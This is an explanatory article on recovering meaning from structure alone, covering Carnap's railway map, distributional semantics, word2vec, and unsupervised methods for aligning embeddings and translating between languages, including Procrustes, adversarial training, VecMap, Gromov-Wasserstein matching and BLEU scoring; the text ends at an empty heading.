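# Recovering meaning from structure alone: unsupervised translation and the alignment of representations without paired data

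## What does it mean to recover meaning from structure alone?

Unsupervised alignment is the task of matching the items of two collections, such as the words of two languages or two neural networks' internal representations of texts and images, without a dictionary or any examples of corresponding items. The matching relies only on comparing how the items within each collection relate to one another. Computer scientists took up the problem largely for the sake of translation, but it raises an older philosophical question about how far a pattern of relations can identify the things that stand in it.

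In *The Logical Structure of the World*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1928) imagines a map of the Eurasian railway network that shows every station as an unnamed point. The map is at least as distorted as those in ticket offices, so only its connections are reliable, not its distances or shapes. To identify the stations, Carnap compares it with a second map, which has names and stands in for the actual railway. He starts with the junctions where the most lines meet. If there are twenty junctions with eight lines each, he counts the stations along each line up to the next junction. This gives eight numbers per junction, and hardly any two junctions will share all eight. If some do, he compares the junctions around them by whether they connect directly, how many stations lie between them, and how many lines meet at each. If that fails too, he moves on to the neighbours' neighbours. Once one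 point is named, the others follow easily, because very few names are possible for the points beside it.

The procedure fails if two stations occupy exactly equivalent places in the network, because no survey of the connections can then tell them apart. Carnap's remedy was to add diagrams of other relations, such as roads or telephone lines, again without labels. He concluded that structure can often single out individual objects if the domain is not too narrow and the relations are varied enough. *Carnap's Logical Structure of the World* (Pincock, 2009) explains that his motive was the objectivity of science. Experiences differ from person to person, and Carnap thought that only their structure could be shared.

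Carnap's example is easier than translation in one respect, because both of his maps depict the same railway. Two languages provide at best two similar networks, and someone has to decide which relations within a language count as the lines.

### Word use as evidence of meaning

For words, the relevant structure is the contexts in which they appear. In the 1950s, several linguists proposed that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". A reader new to the word might read about ongchoi sautéed with garlic, ongchoi served over rice, and ongchoi leaves in a salty sauce. Having seen spinach, chard and collard greens in similar sentences, the reader can guess that ongchoi is a leafy green vegetable without being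 shown the plant.

The American linguist Zellig Harris stated the distributional hypothesis in terms of differences between words. In a passage quoted in Sahlgren's *The distributional hypothesis* (2008), he says that if A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, the distributions of A and B will often differ more too. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) retells his example: "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in nearly all the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. This form of the hypothesis suits matching by structure particularly well, because one can compare a table of differences across two languages without knowing either. But Harris was describing a tendency, and he noted that people can say they "bumped into a pole" after a small accident or after meeting an East European.

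The slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. In his example, "cow" appears with "milk" and "milking", while "tigress" and "lioness" do not, which already distinguishes the words. But Firth held that such company indicates only part of a word's meaning, alongside grammar, sound and what he called the context of situation, which includes the people, objects and events around an utterance. Brunila and LaViolette complain, with some justice, that language technology cites Firth and Harris together and ignores how much their views differed. Harris wanted an account of language that needed nothing from outside language, while Firth refused to separate words from their social setting. A program that reads only text works with Harris's kind of evidence.

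Sahlgren traces Harris's view back to Ferdinand de Saussure, the founder of structural linguistics, who held that a word's role in a language consists in its differences from the other words. French "mouton" and English "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat, and French does not. The two words therefore relate differently to the other words in their languages. Even a perfect record of how each language is used would not produce two identical networks of words, which is a small caution for attempts to align languages by their structure.

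### How training turns contexts into embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent an item such as a word, a text or an image. The simplest kind for words is a list of counts. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia of how often the context words "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near a given word. The counts are 442, 8 and 2 for "cherry", 5, 1683 and 1670 for "digital", and 5, 3982 and 3325 for "information". Two such vectors are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them. This is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information", and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

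Count vectors are long, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero. The word2vec software, which dates from 2013, produces short dense vectors instead, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. Its skip-gram method begins by giving every word a random vector (two, in fact: one for the word as a target and one for the word as context). It then runs through a body of text. Where "apricot" stands near "jam", the pair serves as a positive example; random words such as "Tolstoy" serve as negative ones. For a target vector w and a context vector c, the model computes the probability that the two words really are neighbours as

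σ(c · w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w)),

where c · w is their dot product. After each example the algorithm shifts the vectors slightly, raising the dot product for true neighbours and lowering it for the random words. Nobody needs the predictions as such. At the end one throws the task away and keeps the vectors. Words with similar neighbours have been pulled towards the same context vectors, and therefore lie close together.

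Each coordinate of a count vector has a known meaning; the first number above, for example, corresponds to "pie". The coordinates of a word2vec vector have no clear interpretation and depend on the random starting values, so training twice on the same text gives "cat" two vectors that point in unrelated directions. *Word Embeddings* (2020) concludes that the distance between a word's vectors in the two spaces is uninformative. The two spaces may still share a representation geometry, which is the pattern of distances or similarities among the embeddings, regardless of the coordinates used. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) make the stronger claim that a single vector holds semantic information only in relation to the others.

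The geometry does not have to carry over, because embeddings that do equally well at the training task can have different distances between words. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that the usual training objectives depend on the context vectors U and the word vectors V only through their product UV. For any invertible matrix C, replacing V with CV and U with UC⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, since UC⁻¹CV = UV, so the new vectors fit the text exactly as well as the old ones. Some of these replacements only rotate the space, but others stretch it and change the angles between words. For vectors of 300 numbers, the invertible matrices have 90,000 degrees of freedom, of which rotations and reflections account for 44,850. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) notes the same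 freedom in models that place a prediction layer on top of their embeddings, because that layer can undo the stretching.

The training procedure is more helpful than the objective. Each skip-gram update adds multiples of other vectors to a word's vector, and the sizes of those multiples depend only on dot products. Rotating all the starting vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so each later update is the original update, rotated. Two runs that began as rotations of each other and saw the same examples in the same order would therefore remain rotations of each other throughout training. Real runs begin from independent random vectors, so for them this argument is a reason to expect similar distances between vectors, but not a guarantee.

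### Paired data, unpaired data and alignment maps

An alignment map is a function that sends each item's embedding in one space to the embedding of the corresponding item in the other. ("Alignment" here is unrelated to AI safety.) The simplest candidate is an orthogonal map, a rotation or reflection, which changes the coordinates but keeps all distances. A matrix A is orthogonal if multiplying it by its transpose gives the identity matrix. Here are three invented two-dimensional embeddings, shown unchanged, after a quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and after a map that doubles the first coordinate and so is not orthogonal.

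| | Original | Quarter turn | First coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) | (8, 1) |
| dog | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | (8, 3) |
| truck | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| distance cat–dog | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| distance cat–truck | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| distance dog–truck | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.25 |

The quarter turn changes every vector but preserves the distances between them. The converse is also approximately true. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) observes that if the similarities between words are almost the same in two training runs, then under mild conditions an almost orthogonal map takes one set of vectors to the other.

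Networks can differ by more than this. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two image classifiers, one of which encodes a Persian cat in 512 numbers and the other in 2,048. No rotation can turn a list of 512 numbers into a list of 2,048. We can still check whether the cat is closer to other cats than to vehicles in both networks, which is why so much of the work in this field relies on distances.

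An alignment map is easier to find with paired data, which are examples known to correspond across the two sides, such as a sentence and its translation or an image and its caption. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) show how much a few pairs can help in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They choose a fixed set of anchor items that both models have encoded, and describe every other item by its similarities to the anchors. Rotation doesn't change these similarities, so two models that differ by a rotation give the same item the same description. The anchors are the pairs, and without them the two models' lists of similarities would have no common order.

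Unpaired data are samples from both sides with no known correspondence between them, such as a collection of English text and a collection of Finnish text whose subjects need not match. In *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs*, Kalinowski and An (2020) give the usual reason for working with unpaired data. Compiling word pairs by hand takes a great many hours, and may not be feasible at all for languages with few lexical resources. Given a map between the two sides, one could find the pairs by looking for the nearest vector on the other side, and given enough pairs, one could calculate the map, but with unpaired data one has neither. Carnap got around this problem by starting with the junctions with eight lines, which were distinctive enough to recognise from the connections alone.

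### Similarity, matching and meaning

Three claims are easy to confuse here, but they need different evidence: that two structures are similar, that someone can find the matching between them without paired data, and that the matching gives meaning.

Similarity is the easiest to measure, but the measurement usually relies on pairs. Ramidi and Scharp describe a common method, representational similarity analysis, which computes a table of similarities among a fixed set of items in each space and then correlates the two tables. The correlation makes sense only if each row stands for the same item in both tables, and someone has to know that beforehand. Ramidi and Scharp still call such methods unsupervised, and it's true that nobody fits a map between the spaces. But a high score doesn't show whether someone given the tables with their rows shuffled could match them up again.

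Sometimes that is impossible however similar the structures are. If "truck" in the example above is moved to (0, 2), it lies 4.12 from both "cat" and "dog". A rotated, unlabelled copy of the three points then has exactly the same geometry, but that geometry doesn't determine which of two points is "cat". In the original layout all three distances differ, so only one matching fits. Structures that differ can also sometimes be matched. Two railway maps that disagree about a few branch lines may still be distinctive enough to match every junction. Even when a single matching fits best, it has to be found, and twenty items already allow about 2.4 quintillion matchings.

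In Carnap's example, the names came from the second map. Matching two unnamed maps would show which points correspond, but not that any of them is Omsk. Carnap says that one cannot tell from a bare diagram of connections whether it represents people who know each other or towns linked by telephone lines. He still believed that science could eventually identify everything by structure if it included enough relations. Sahlgren similarly argues that distributional representations fully account for linguistic meaning, assuming that such meaning consists in differences between words. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share much of their geometry but deny that this shows the geometry reflects a fundamental level of reality. They treat what makes a representation meaningful as a separate philosophical question.

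A translator can ignore much of that dispute. If one side is a language people already understand, a correct matching lets them read the other side, and the meaning comes from the language they know. The problem is harder for a system that has only its own structure and no one to interpret it.

Both cases arise for a technical-only model, which is trained on data such as code, mathematics, molecules or physical measurements, without text about people, as some proposals for safer AI recommend. Such a model would have no ready-made pairs linking its representations to human concepts. People trying to read those representations, or the model itself if it later encountered human writing, might therefore have to rely almost entirely on structure. Whether structure would be enough depends partly on how much the model's representations and human concepts describe the same parts of the world.

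## How can the words of two languages be matched without a dictionary?

Suppose a language has four words, A, B, C and D, and the distances between their embeddings are AB = 3, AC = 4, AD = 6, BC = 5, BD = 7 and CD = 8. Another language has the words P, Q, R and S, with PR = 3, RS = 4, PS = 5, QR = 6, PQ = 7 and QS = 8. Both lists contain the same six distances, but we don't know which word translates which, and the words can be paired in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways.

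Only one of the 24 matchings preserves every distance. The distance 3 occurs once in each language, so A and B must correspond to P and R in some order. The distance 4 also occurs once in each, so A and C must correspond to R and S, again in some order. A is in both pairs in the first language and R is in both pairs in the second, so R translates A. Then P translates B, S translates C, and Q is left for D. The other four distances also match.

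We can compare imperfect matchings by giving each a score. The score is the sum, over the six pairs of words, of the squared difference between the distance separating the two words and the distance separating their supposed translations. The correct matching scores 0. Exchanging the translations of A and B gives 4, as does exchanging those of B and C, and the worst of the 24 matchings scores 68. Distances in real languages agree only roughly, so a wrong matching can score as well as the correct one. If RS were 5 and PS were 4, the correct matching would tie with the one that exchanges A and B, at a score of 2.

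Long before word2vec, Rapp (1995), in *Identifying Word Translations in Non-Parallel Texts*, proposed finding translations in much this way, using counts of how often words occur near each other. His example uses six English words and their German translations. In both languages he marks the pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict: blue with green, blue with sky, green with plant, and school with teacher. He then reorders the English table until its marks fall in the same places as the German ones. Rapp does not mention that more than one order achieves this. The marks form a chain, sky–blue–green–plant, and a separate pair, school–teacher. Reversing the chain preserves all the marks, and so does exchanging "school" and "teacher". Four of the 720 possible matchings therefore fit perfectly, and two of those pair "sky" with "Pflanze" (plant). A rearrangement that preserves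 all the marks is called a symmetry, and searching longer cannot determine which matching is correct without more detailed measurements.

Rapp also tried real counts for 100 English words and their German translations, taken from 33 million words of English text and 46 million of German. The more German words he moved out of their correct places, the worse the two tables agreed on average. But he found some arrangements that agreed quite well even with many words misplaced. He knew the correct order from the start, so he had measured how similar the structures were but had not yet found the matching.

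### Fitting a map to known translations

The problem is much easier if some translations are known. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, plotted the vectors of a few number and animal words in English and Spanish, turned the plots by hand, and saw similar arrangements. Their explanation was that languages share concepts grounded in the real world, such as that a cat is an animal smaller than a dog. They took the 5,000 most frequent words of one language, obtained translations from Google Translate, and fitted the matrix W that minimises

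Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ is the vector of the i-th word and zᵢ is the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, one multiplies its vector by W and picks the word in the other language whose vector has the highest cosine with the result.

Mikolov and his co-authors tested the map on the next 1,000 most frequent words. With vectors trained on a fairly small collection of text, the top candidate was right for 33% of words from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Training on several billion words raised the English–Spanish figure to 53%. The figure of almost 90% in the paper's abstract counts a word as correct if its translation is among the top five candidates, and it covers only about half of the test words, those whose mapped vectors landed closest to the vector of a Spanish word.

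This W may stretch and skew the space. Later researchers got better results by allowing only orthogonal maps, for which there is a closed-form solution called the Procrustes step. Put the vectors of the known words in the columns of a matrix X, and those of their translations, in the same order, in the columns of Y. The orthogonal map with the smallest squared error is

W* = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

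If the vectors are centred on zero, YXᵀ is, up to a constant factor, their cross-covariance matrix, which measures how each coordinate in one language varies with each coordinate in the other across the matched words. The singular value decomposition factors a matrix into a rotation or reflection Vᵀ, followed by a stretch Σ along the axes and another rotation or reflection U. The Procrustes step drops the stretch and uses UVᵀ as the map.

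The proof uses the fact that an orthogonal W preserves the lengths of the vectors in X, so minimising ‖WX − Y‖² is equivalent to maximising the sum of the dot products between mapped words and their translations. That sum is the trace of WXYᵀ, which equals the trace of (UᵀWV)Σ. Since UᵀWV is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1. Σ is diagonal and has no negative entries, so the trace is largest when UᵀWV is the identity matrix, which means W = UVᵀ.

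The method assumes that one rotation fits the whole vocabulary, which is only approximately true. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) fitted separate linear maps to different neighbourhoods of the embedding space. The maps differed, and each translated the words of its own neighbourhood better than a single global map did.

### Why the starting point matters

Without a dictionary, one can start with a guessed map, use it to pair each word with its nearest neighbour in the other language, apply the Procrustes step to these pairs to get a new map, and repeat. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) call this self-learning in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*. The procedure always converges, but it may stop at a local optimum, a solution that neither step can improve even though a very different one would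 be much better.

Starting from a random rotation almost always leads to a bad local optimum. Nearly all of the first pairs are wrong, and the Procrustes step fits a map to them. The new map moves the wrongly paired words closer together, so many of them remain nearest neighbours in the next round. When Artetxe and colleagues ran their method without its usual first guess, the best of ten runs correctly translated 0.07% of the test words from English to Italian. An earlier version of the method reached 37% on the same test when it started from only 25 known word pairs. Twenty-five pairs are too few to determine a rotation of a 300-dimensional space, but they evidently give the loop enough correct matches to find more.

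Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, base their first guess on the overall shape of the two clouds of word vectors. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a cloud is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and so on. Hoshen and Wolf describe the 5,000 most frequent words of each language by their positions along the top 50 directions, and first assume that the directions correspond in order. Their version of the loop also penalises maps that don't return a word to its original position after mapping it to the other language and back.

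The procedure has random elements, so the researchers ran it 500 times and kept the run in which mapped words landed closest to real words. Only 16.8% of runs converged for English and Spanish, and 1.2% for English and Arabic. After further refinement, the selected run reached 84.1% accuracy from Spanish to English. Without the principal components, or with all 300 of them, even the best of 500 runs between English and Spanish translated no words correctly. The assumption that the word vectors of different languages spread out along similar main directions is evidently only just accurate enough to be useful.

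### Adversarial training and the correction for hubs

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, obtained the starting map by adversarial training, in which two models have opposite objectives. One of them, the discriminator, is a small neural network that takes a vector and outputs the probability that it is a mapped source word, as opposed to a word of the target language. Its training minimises

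L_D = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(source | Wxᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ log P(target | yⱼ),

which rewards correct labels. The map W is trained on the same expression with the labels exchanged:

L_W = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(target | Wxᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ log P(source | yⱼ).

Training alternates between the two models. As the discriminator improves at telling the clouds apart, the updates to W turn the source cloud so that it overlaps the target cloud more closely. After each update, the algorithm replaces W by 1.01W − 0.01(WWᵀ)W, which leaves an orthogonal matrix unchanged and moves other matrices closer to orthogonality. The discriminator's inputs come only from the 50,000 most frequent words, because rare words have less reliable vectors.

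Neither formula uses paired words. The method relies on each word lying near its translation once the two clouds coincide as a whole. This would fail for a cloud that looked the same from several directions, and training may not find the right rotation even for a suitable cloud. When Artetxe and colleagues ran the published code ten times on English and Italian vectors trained on separate web crawls, only three runs exceeded 5% accuracy.

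A refinement stage then takes the most frequent words, keeps the pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour, and applies the Procrustes step to those pairs. Conneau's group found that repeating this stage with the improved map usually added less than one percentage point.

Nearest neighbours are less reliable than they sound. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some vectors, known as hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others, and would turn up as the translation of many unrelated words. To correct for this, Conneau and colleagues introduced cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

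CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y).

Here r_T(Wx) is the average cosine between the mapped word and its ten nearest neighbours in the target language, and r_S(y) is the average cosine between the target word and its ten nearest mapped source words. A hub has a high r_S, which lowers its score. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a mapped word has a cosine of 0.70 with a hub and 0.65 with its correct translation, and that r_T is 0.50. If r_S is 0.60 for the hub and 0.45 for the translation, the hub scores 1.40 − 0.50 − 0.60 = 0.30 and the translation scores 1.30 − 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.35, so CSLS picks the translation. With the adversarial map alone, CSLS raised Spanish-to-English accuracy from 71.3% to 79.7%.

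Researchers normally choose training settings, and decide when to stop training, by checking accuracy on known answers, which here would require a dictionary. The method instead translated the 10,000 most frequent source words with CSLS and computed the average cosine similarity between the mapped words and their supposed translations. This average rose and fell with the true accuracy during training. It is a rule of thumb, since a wrong map could also place words close to the wrong neighbours, but without something like it the method would not really be unsupervised.

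The table gives the percentage of 1,500 test words whose top candidate, out of 200,000, was a listed translation. All the figures use CSLS and vectors trained on Wikipedia. Each cell gives the figure for translation from English first, then the figure for translation into English.

| Other language | Procrustes step with 5,000 known words | Adversarial map only | Adversarial map and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
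| Spanish | 81.4 / 82.9 | 75.7 / 79.7 | 81.7 / 83.3 |
| French | 81.1 / 82.4 | 77.8 / 71.2 | 82.3 / 82.1 |
| German | 73.5 / 72.4 | 70.1 / 66.4 | 74.0 / 72.2 |
| Russian | 51.7 / 63.7 | 37.2 / 48.1 | 44.0 / 59.1 |
| Chinese | 42.7 / 36.7 | 23.4 / 28.3 | 32.5 / 31.4 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 / 25.3 | 18.6 / 16.6 | 28.2 / 25.6 |

The 83.3% from Spanish to English slightly exceeds the result with a dictionary. According to the paper, this is because refinement can draw on more than 5,000 word pairs. When Hoshen and Wolf gave the dictionary-based map the same refinement, it moved back ahead, at 83.9%. So the dictionary still helps, though very little for Spanish, French and German, and more for Russian and Chinese.

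### Starting from similarity profiles

The method of Artetxe and colleagues, known by the name of its software, VecMap, gets its first guess from the similarities within each language. In the four-word example, list each word's distances to the other three in increasing order:

| First language | Distances | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 6 | R |
| B | 3, 5, 7 | P |
| C | 4, 5, 8 | S |
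| D | 6, 7, 8 | Q |

Each of the four profiles occurs exactly once in each language, so the profiles alone give the correct matching. The distances must be sorted because an unsorted list follows the order of its own language's vocabulary, and comparing it with a list from the other language would require the missing dictionary. However, a sorted profile no longer shows which word each distance leads to.

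VecMap does the same with similarities among the 4,000 most frequent words. It first scales every vector to length 1, centres the vectors, and scales them again, so that dot products are cosines. If the rows of X are these vectors, XXᵀ contains all the similarities. The program takes the matrix square root of XXᵀ, because that worked better in practice, sorts each row, and pairs words whose sorted rows are similar.

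Matching words by their profiles would be enough if the two spaces had exactly the same geometry and no two words had the same profile. In real languages it produces a very poor dictionary. For English and Italian, only 0.52% of its translations were right. The map fitted to this dictionary was still better than a random one. The average cosine between mapped words and their true translations was 0.112, compared with 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best map fitted to a real dictionary. This is plausibly because errors in the pairs point in many different directions and partly cancel in the Procrustes step, whereas the correct pairs all point to the same rotation. Some wrong pairs may also have helped by matching words of a similar kind.

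Plain self-learning still got stuck in bad solutions from this starting point, so VecMap changes the pairing step in several ways. It ignores a random 90% of the similarities at first and keeps a larger share each time progress stalls, which can help it escape a bad solution early on. It restricts the pairing to the 20,000 most frequent words and uses CSLS. It also pairs words in both directions, because some target words would otherwise appear many times and others never. After the loop converges, a final step gives more weight to the dimensions on which the two languages agree best.

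Removing either the first guess or the CSLS correction reduced accuracy for English and Italian to practically zero. The full method succeeded in all ten runs on each of the four language pairs tested with vectors from separate text collections. Average accuracy was 48.1% from English to Italian, 48.2% to German, 37.3% to Spanish and 32.6% to Finnish. The method beat every earlier one in the comparison, including those given a dictionary of 5,000 words, except on Finnish, where it fell 0.3 points short. Accuracy was much higher with Wikipedia vectors, mainly because Wikipedia covers similar subjects in different languages.

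### Solving for the rotation and the matching together

The loop of pairing and rotating can also be written as a single problem. Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, put one word in each row of X and Y and minimise

‖XQ − PY‖²

over both Q and P. Q is an orthogonal matrix, and P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of Y so that every word has exactly one partner. For a fixed P, the Procrustes step gives the best Q. For a fixed Q, finding the best P is a standard assignment problem. Its smallest total squared distance, divided by the number of words, is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two clouds if each cloud has a total weight of 1. Each half is therefore solvable exactly, but the combination is not, and simply alternating between them soon ends in a bad local minimum.

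The one-to-one pairing removes the hub problem during training, since no word can be the partner of two others. It also wrongly assumes that every word has a single counterpart (English "know" covers both "saber" and "conocer" in Spanish). The algorithm draws a random batch of words from each language, finds the best pairing within the batch, adjusts Q slightly to bring the pairs closer together, and repeats with a new batch. A batch of 500 words from each language contains few translations, so most of the pairs are only approximate. Larger batches represent the two clouds better. English-to-Spanish accuracy rose from 68.5% with batches of 100 to 76.3% with batches of 1,600, before refinement and without a correction for hubs.

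For a starting point, Grave's group eliminates the unknown rotation. The tables of dot products K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ are unaffected by rotation, so one can look for the reordering that makes them agree:

minimise ‖K_X P − P K_Y‖².

This problem is still intractable in general when P must be a permutation. It becomes convex if P can divide a word among several partners, provided only that its entries are not negative and each row and column adds up to 1. A convex problem has no bad local minima, so the search can begin anywhere. The resulting fractional matching may be a poor dictionary, but a Procrustes step turns it into an initial Q. The calculation takes a lot of computation, and Grave's group applied it only to the 2,500 most frequent words.

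They tested how much this start helps by matching English with English, where the correct answer is known. When the two sets of embeddings differed only in random elements of training, accuracy was 70% from a random start and 100% from the convex start. When they also differed in the training text, accuracy rose from 62% to 100% with the convex start. It rose from 39% to 98.7% when they also differed in the width of the context window, and from 59% to 98.5% when they also differed in the training algorithm. Two training runs on the same language can therefore preserve enough geometry to match nearly all words without any known pairs, at least among the 10,000 most frequent.

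After refinement, the method reached 84.1% accuracy from Spanish to English, close to the 84.2% reached with a dictionary. The gap was larger from English to Russian, at 43.7% compared with 51.3% with a dictionary, since a good initial alignment cannot make up for differences in geometry between the two languages.

### Comparing distances directly

All the maps so far assume that a rotation relates the two spaces. Gromov-Wasserstein matching does without a map. It compares distances within one language with distances within the other, much like the score used for the four words at the beginning. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, minimise

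Σ L(C_ik, C′_jl) Γ_ij Γ_kl, with L(a, b) = ½(a − b)²,

where the sum runs over all words i and k of one language and all words j and l of the other. C and C′ contain the distances or similarities within each language. Γ is a soft matching, whose entry Γ_ij says how much of word i goes to word j. If i goes to j and k goes to l, the term charges for any difference between how i relates to k and how j relates to l. For a one-to-one matching of the four words, the formula gives the earlier score up to a constant factor.

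The algorithm searches for Γ by repeated approximation. Using the current Γ, it calculates a mismatch score for every possible pair i and j. The score is low if i's similarities to other words agree with j's similarities to the words that Γ currently assigns to them. With these scores held fixed, finding the Γ with the lowest total score is an ordinary optimal transport problem, which means moving a quantity from one set of places to another with the least total effort. A small additional term favours spread-out matchings and makes the problem quicker to solve. The algorithm then recalculates the scores from the new Γ and repeats the process. For 20,000 words on each side, evaluating the sum directly would involve 1.6 × 10¹⁷ terms, but a rearrangement for the squared difference reduces the work per round to the order of 10¹³ operations.

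Each word's weights in Γ must add up to a fixed total, which limits how much a hub can be matched, so the finished Γ can serve as a dictionary without CSLS. The method could match embeddings of different dimensions, since it never compares their coordinates. For vocabularies of more than about 20,000 words, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola match a frequent subset and extend the result to the rest with a Procrustes step, which again assumes that the two spaces are related by a rotation. On Wikipedia vectors they reached 81.7% from English to Spanish and 80.4% in the other direction, in 37 minutes on an ordinary processor. The adversarial method took 957 minutes on the same machine.

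The method requires the numbers in C and C′ to be on comparable scales. For vectors from less comparable texts, rescaling both tables to the same range raised accuracy from English to Spanish from 12.5% to 37.6%. Houry, Genans and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Dual Method for Matching Problems* that the objective is also not convex, and that finding its global minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do so efficiently in every case. Fast methods, including theirs, look for local minima, so the result can depend on where the search starts.

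These minima are easier to picture with human bodies than with words. *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (2026) matched body shapes from many random starts and found 25 distinct local minima, corresponding to different permutations of the body parts. Matching an arm to a leg preserves many distances, and correcting the mistake would mean rematching the whole limb at once. The correct matching had the lowest objective value and was reached from more starts than any other, but a single random start could easily miss it. Something similar presumably happens when a whole group of related words is matched to the wrong group.

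Two remedies are common. One is to try several starts and keep the result with the lowest objective value. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025) found that this gave more accurate matchings than a single start. The other remedy is to match large groups before individual items. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), which applies these techniques to data other than words, first matches the centres of clusters and then alternates between pairing and rotating, as in Wasserstein Procrustes. Additional restarts also improved its results and made them less variable.

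### How reliable the accuracy figures are

Most of the percentages for Wikipedia vectors come from the test dictionaries that Conneau's group released as MUSE. For *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) had fluent speakers check the dictionaries between English and five other languages, and found that about a quarter of the entries were proper nouns. Names are a questionable test of translation, and the results for them depend heavily on the texts used. One method translated 89% of a set of names correctly between English and German but only 51% of the same names between English and Danish, probably because the German Wikipedia overlaps more with the English one than the Danish one does.

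The dictionaries also omit many correct answers, so some correct translations are marked wrong. For English and Bulgarian, the evaluators looked at 125 words that one system had translated correctly and another apparently had not. In 54% of these cases, the rejected answer was another valid form of the word, such as "the joke" for "joke", and in a further 19% the dictionary lacked a synonym or a sense. After correction, the gap between the systems shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.1. Differences of a point or two between methods therefore mean very little. But a good or bad starting point can make the difference between roughly 80% and practically zero, which is far too large a gap to come from such errors.

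Mapping methods are no longer the best way to make dictionaries. *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models* (Li, Korhonen and Vulić, 2023) set new records for many language pairs by prompting language models with a few example translations. Without examples, the models still did worse than mapping methods until *Self-Augmented In-Context Learning for Unsupervised Word Translation* (Li, Korhonen and Vulić, 2024) used a model's most confident translations as the examples in its next prompt, another form of self-learning. *How Good is BLI as an Alignment Measure* (Wickramasinghe and de Silva, 2025) found that embeddings trained separately and then aligned mostly do worse than models trained on many languages together. But joint training can link the languages, and some of the multilingual models in that comparison learned from translated sentences. Mapping methods are better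 evidence of what can be recovered from structure alone, because each set of vectors came from text in one language.

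## How does matching words lead to translating whole sentences?

A program can use a dictionary recovered from structure alone to translate a sentence one word at a time, but the results are poor. The French caption "une femme aux cheveux roses habillée en noir parle à un homme" becomes "a woman at hair roses dressed in black speaks to a man". Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*. They were one of two groups that in late 2017 trained neural networks to translate whole sentences without any translated sentences to learn from.

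*Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) identifies three ingredients that unsupervised translation systems share. The first is a rough starting point, usually a dictionary of the kind described in the previous section. The second is a language model, which learns from text in one language what good sentences in that language look like. The third is back-translation, in which the system translates real sentences into the other language and then learns to recover the originals from its own faulty translations.

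### Scoring translations with BLEU

Researchers usually measure progress with BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human reference translation:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4).

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. B, which penalises short outputs, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. The reference for the French caption above is "a woman with pink hair dressed in black talks to a man". The table applies the formula to the outputs of Lample's 2017 system, ignoring the full stop.

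| Training rounds | Output | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word by word) | a woman at hair roses dressed in black speaks to a man | 9/12, 5/11, 2/10, 0/9 | 0 |
| 1 | a woman at glasses dressed in black talking to a man | 8/11, 5/10, 2/9, 0/8 | 0 |
| 2 | a woman at pink hair dressed in black speaks to a man | 10/12, 7/11, 4/10, 2/9 | 46.6 |
| 3 | a woman with pink hair dressed in black is talking to a man | 11/13, 9/12, 7/11, 5/10 | 67.0 |

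The measure is crude. "Speaks to" is a good translation, but it lowers the score as much as a mistake would. The first two sentences score 0 only because they share no four-word sequence with the reference, so researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before applying the formula. Scores can be compared only on the same test set, and even then small differences can come from how each group prepared the text.

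### Denoising and back-translation

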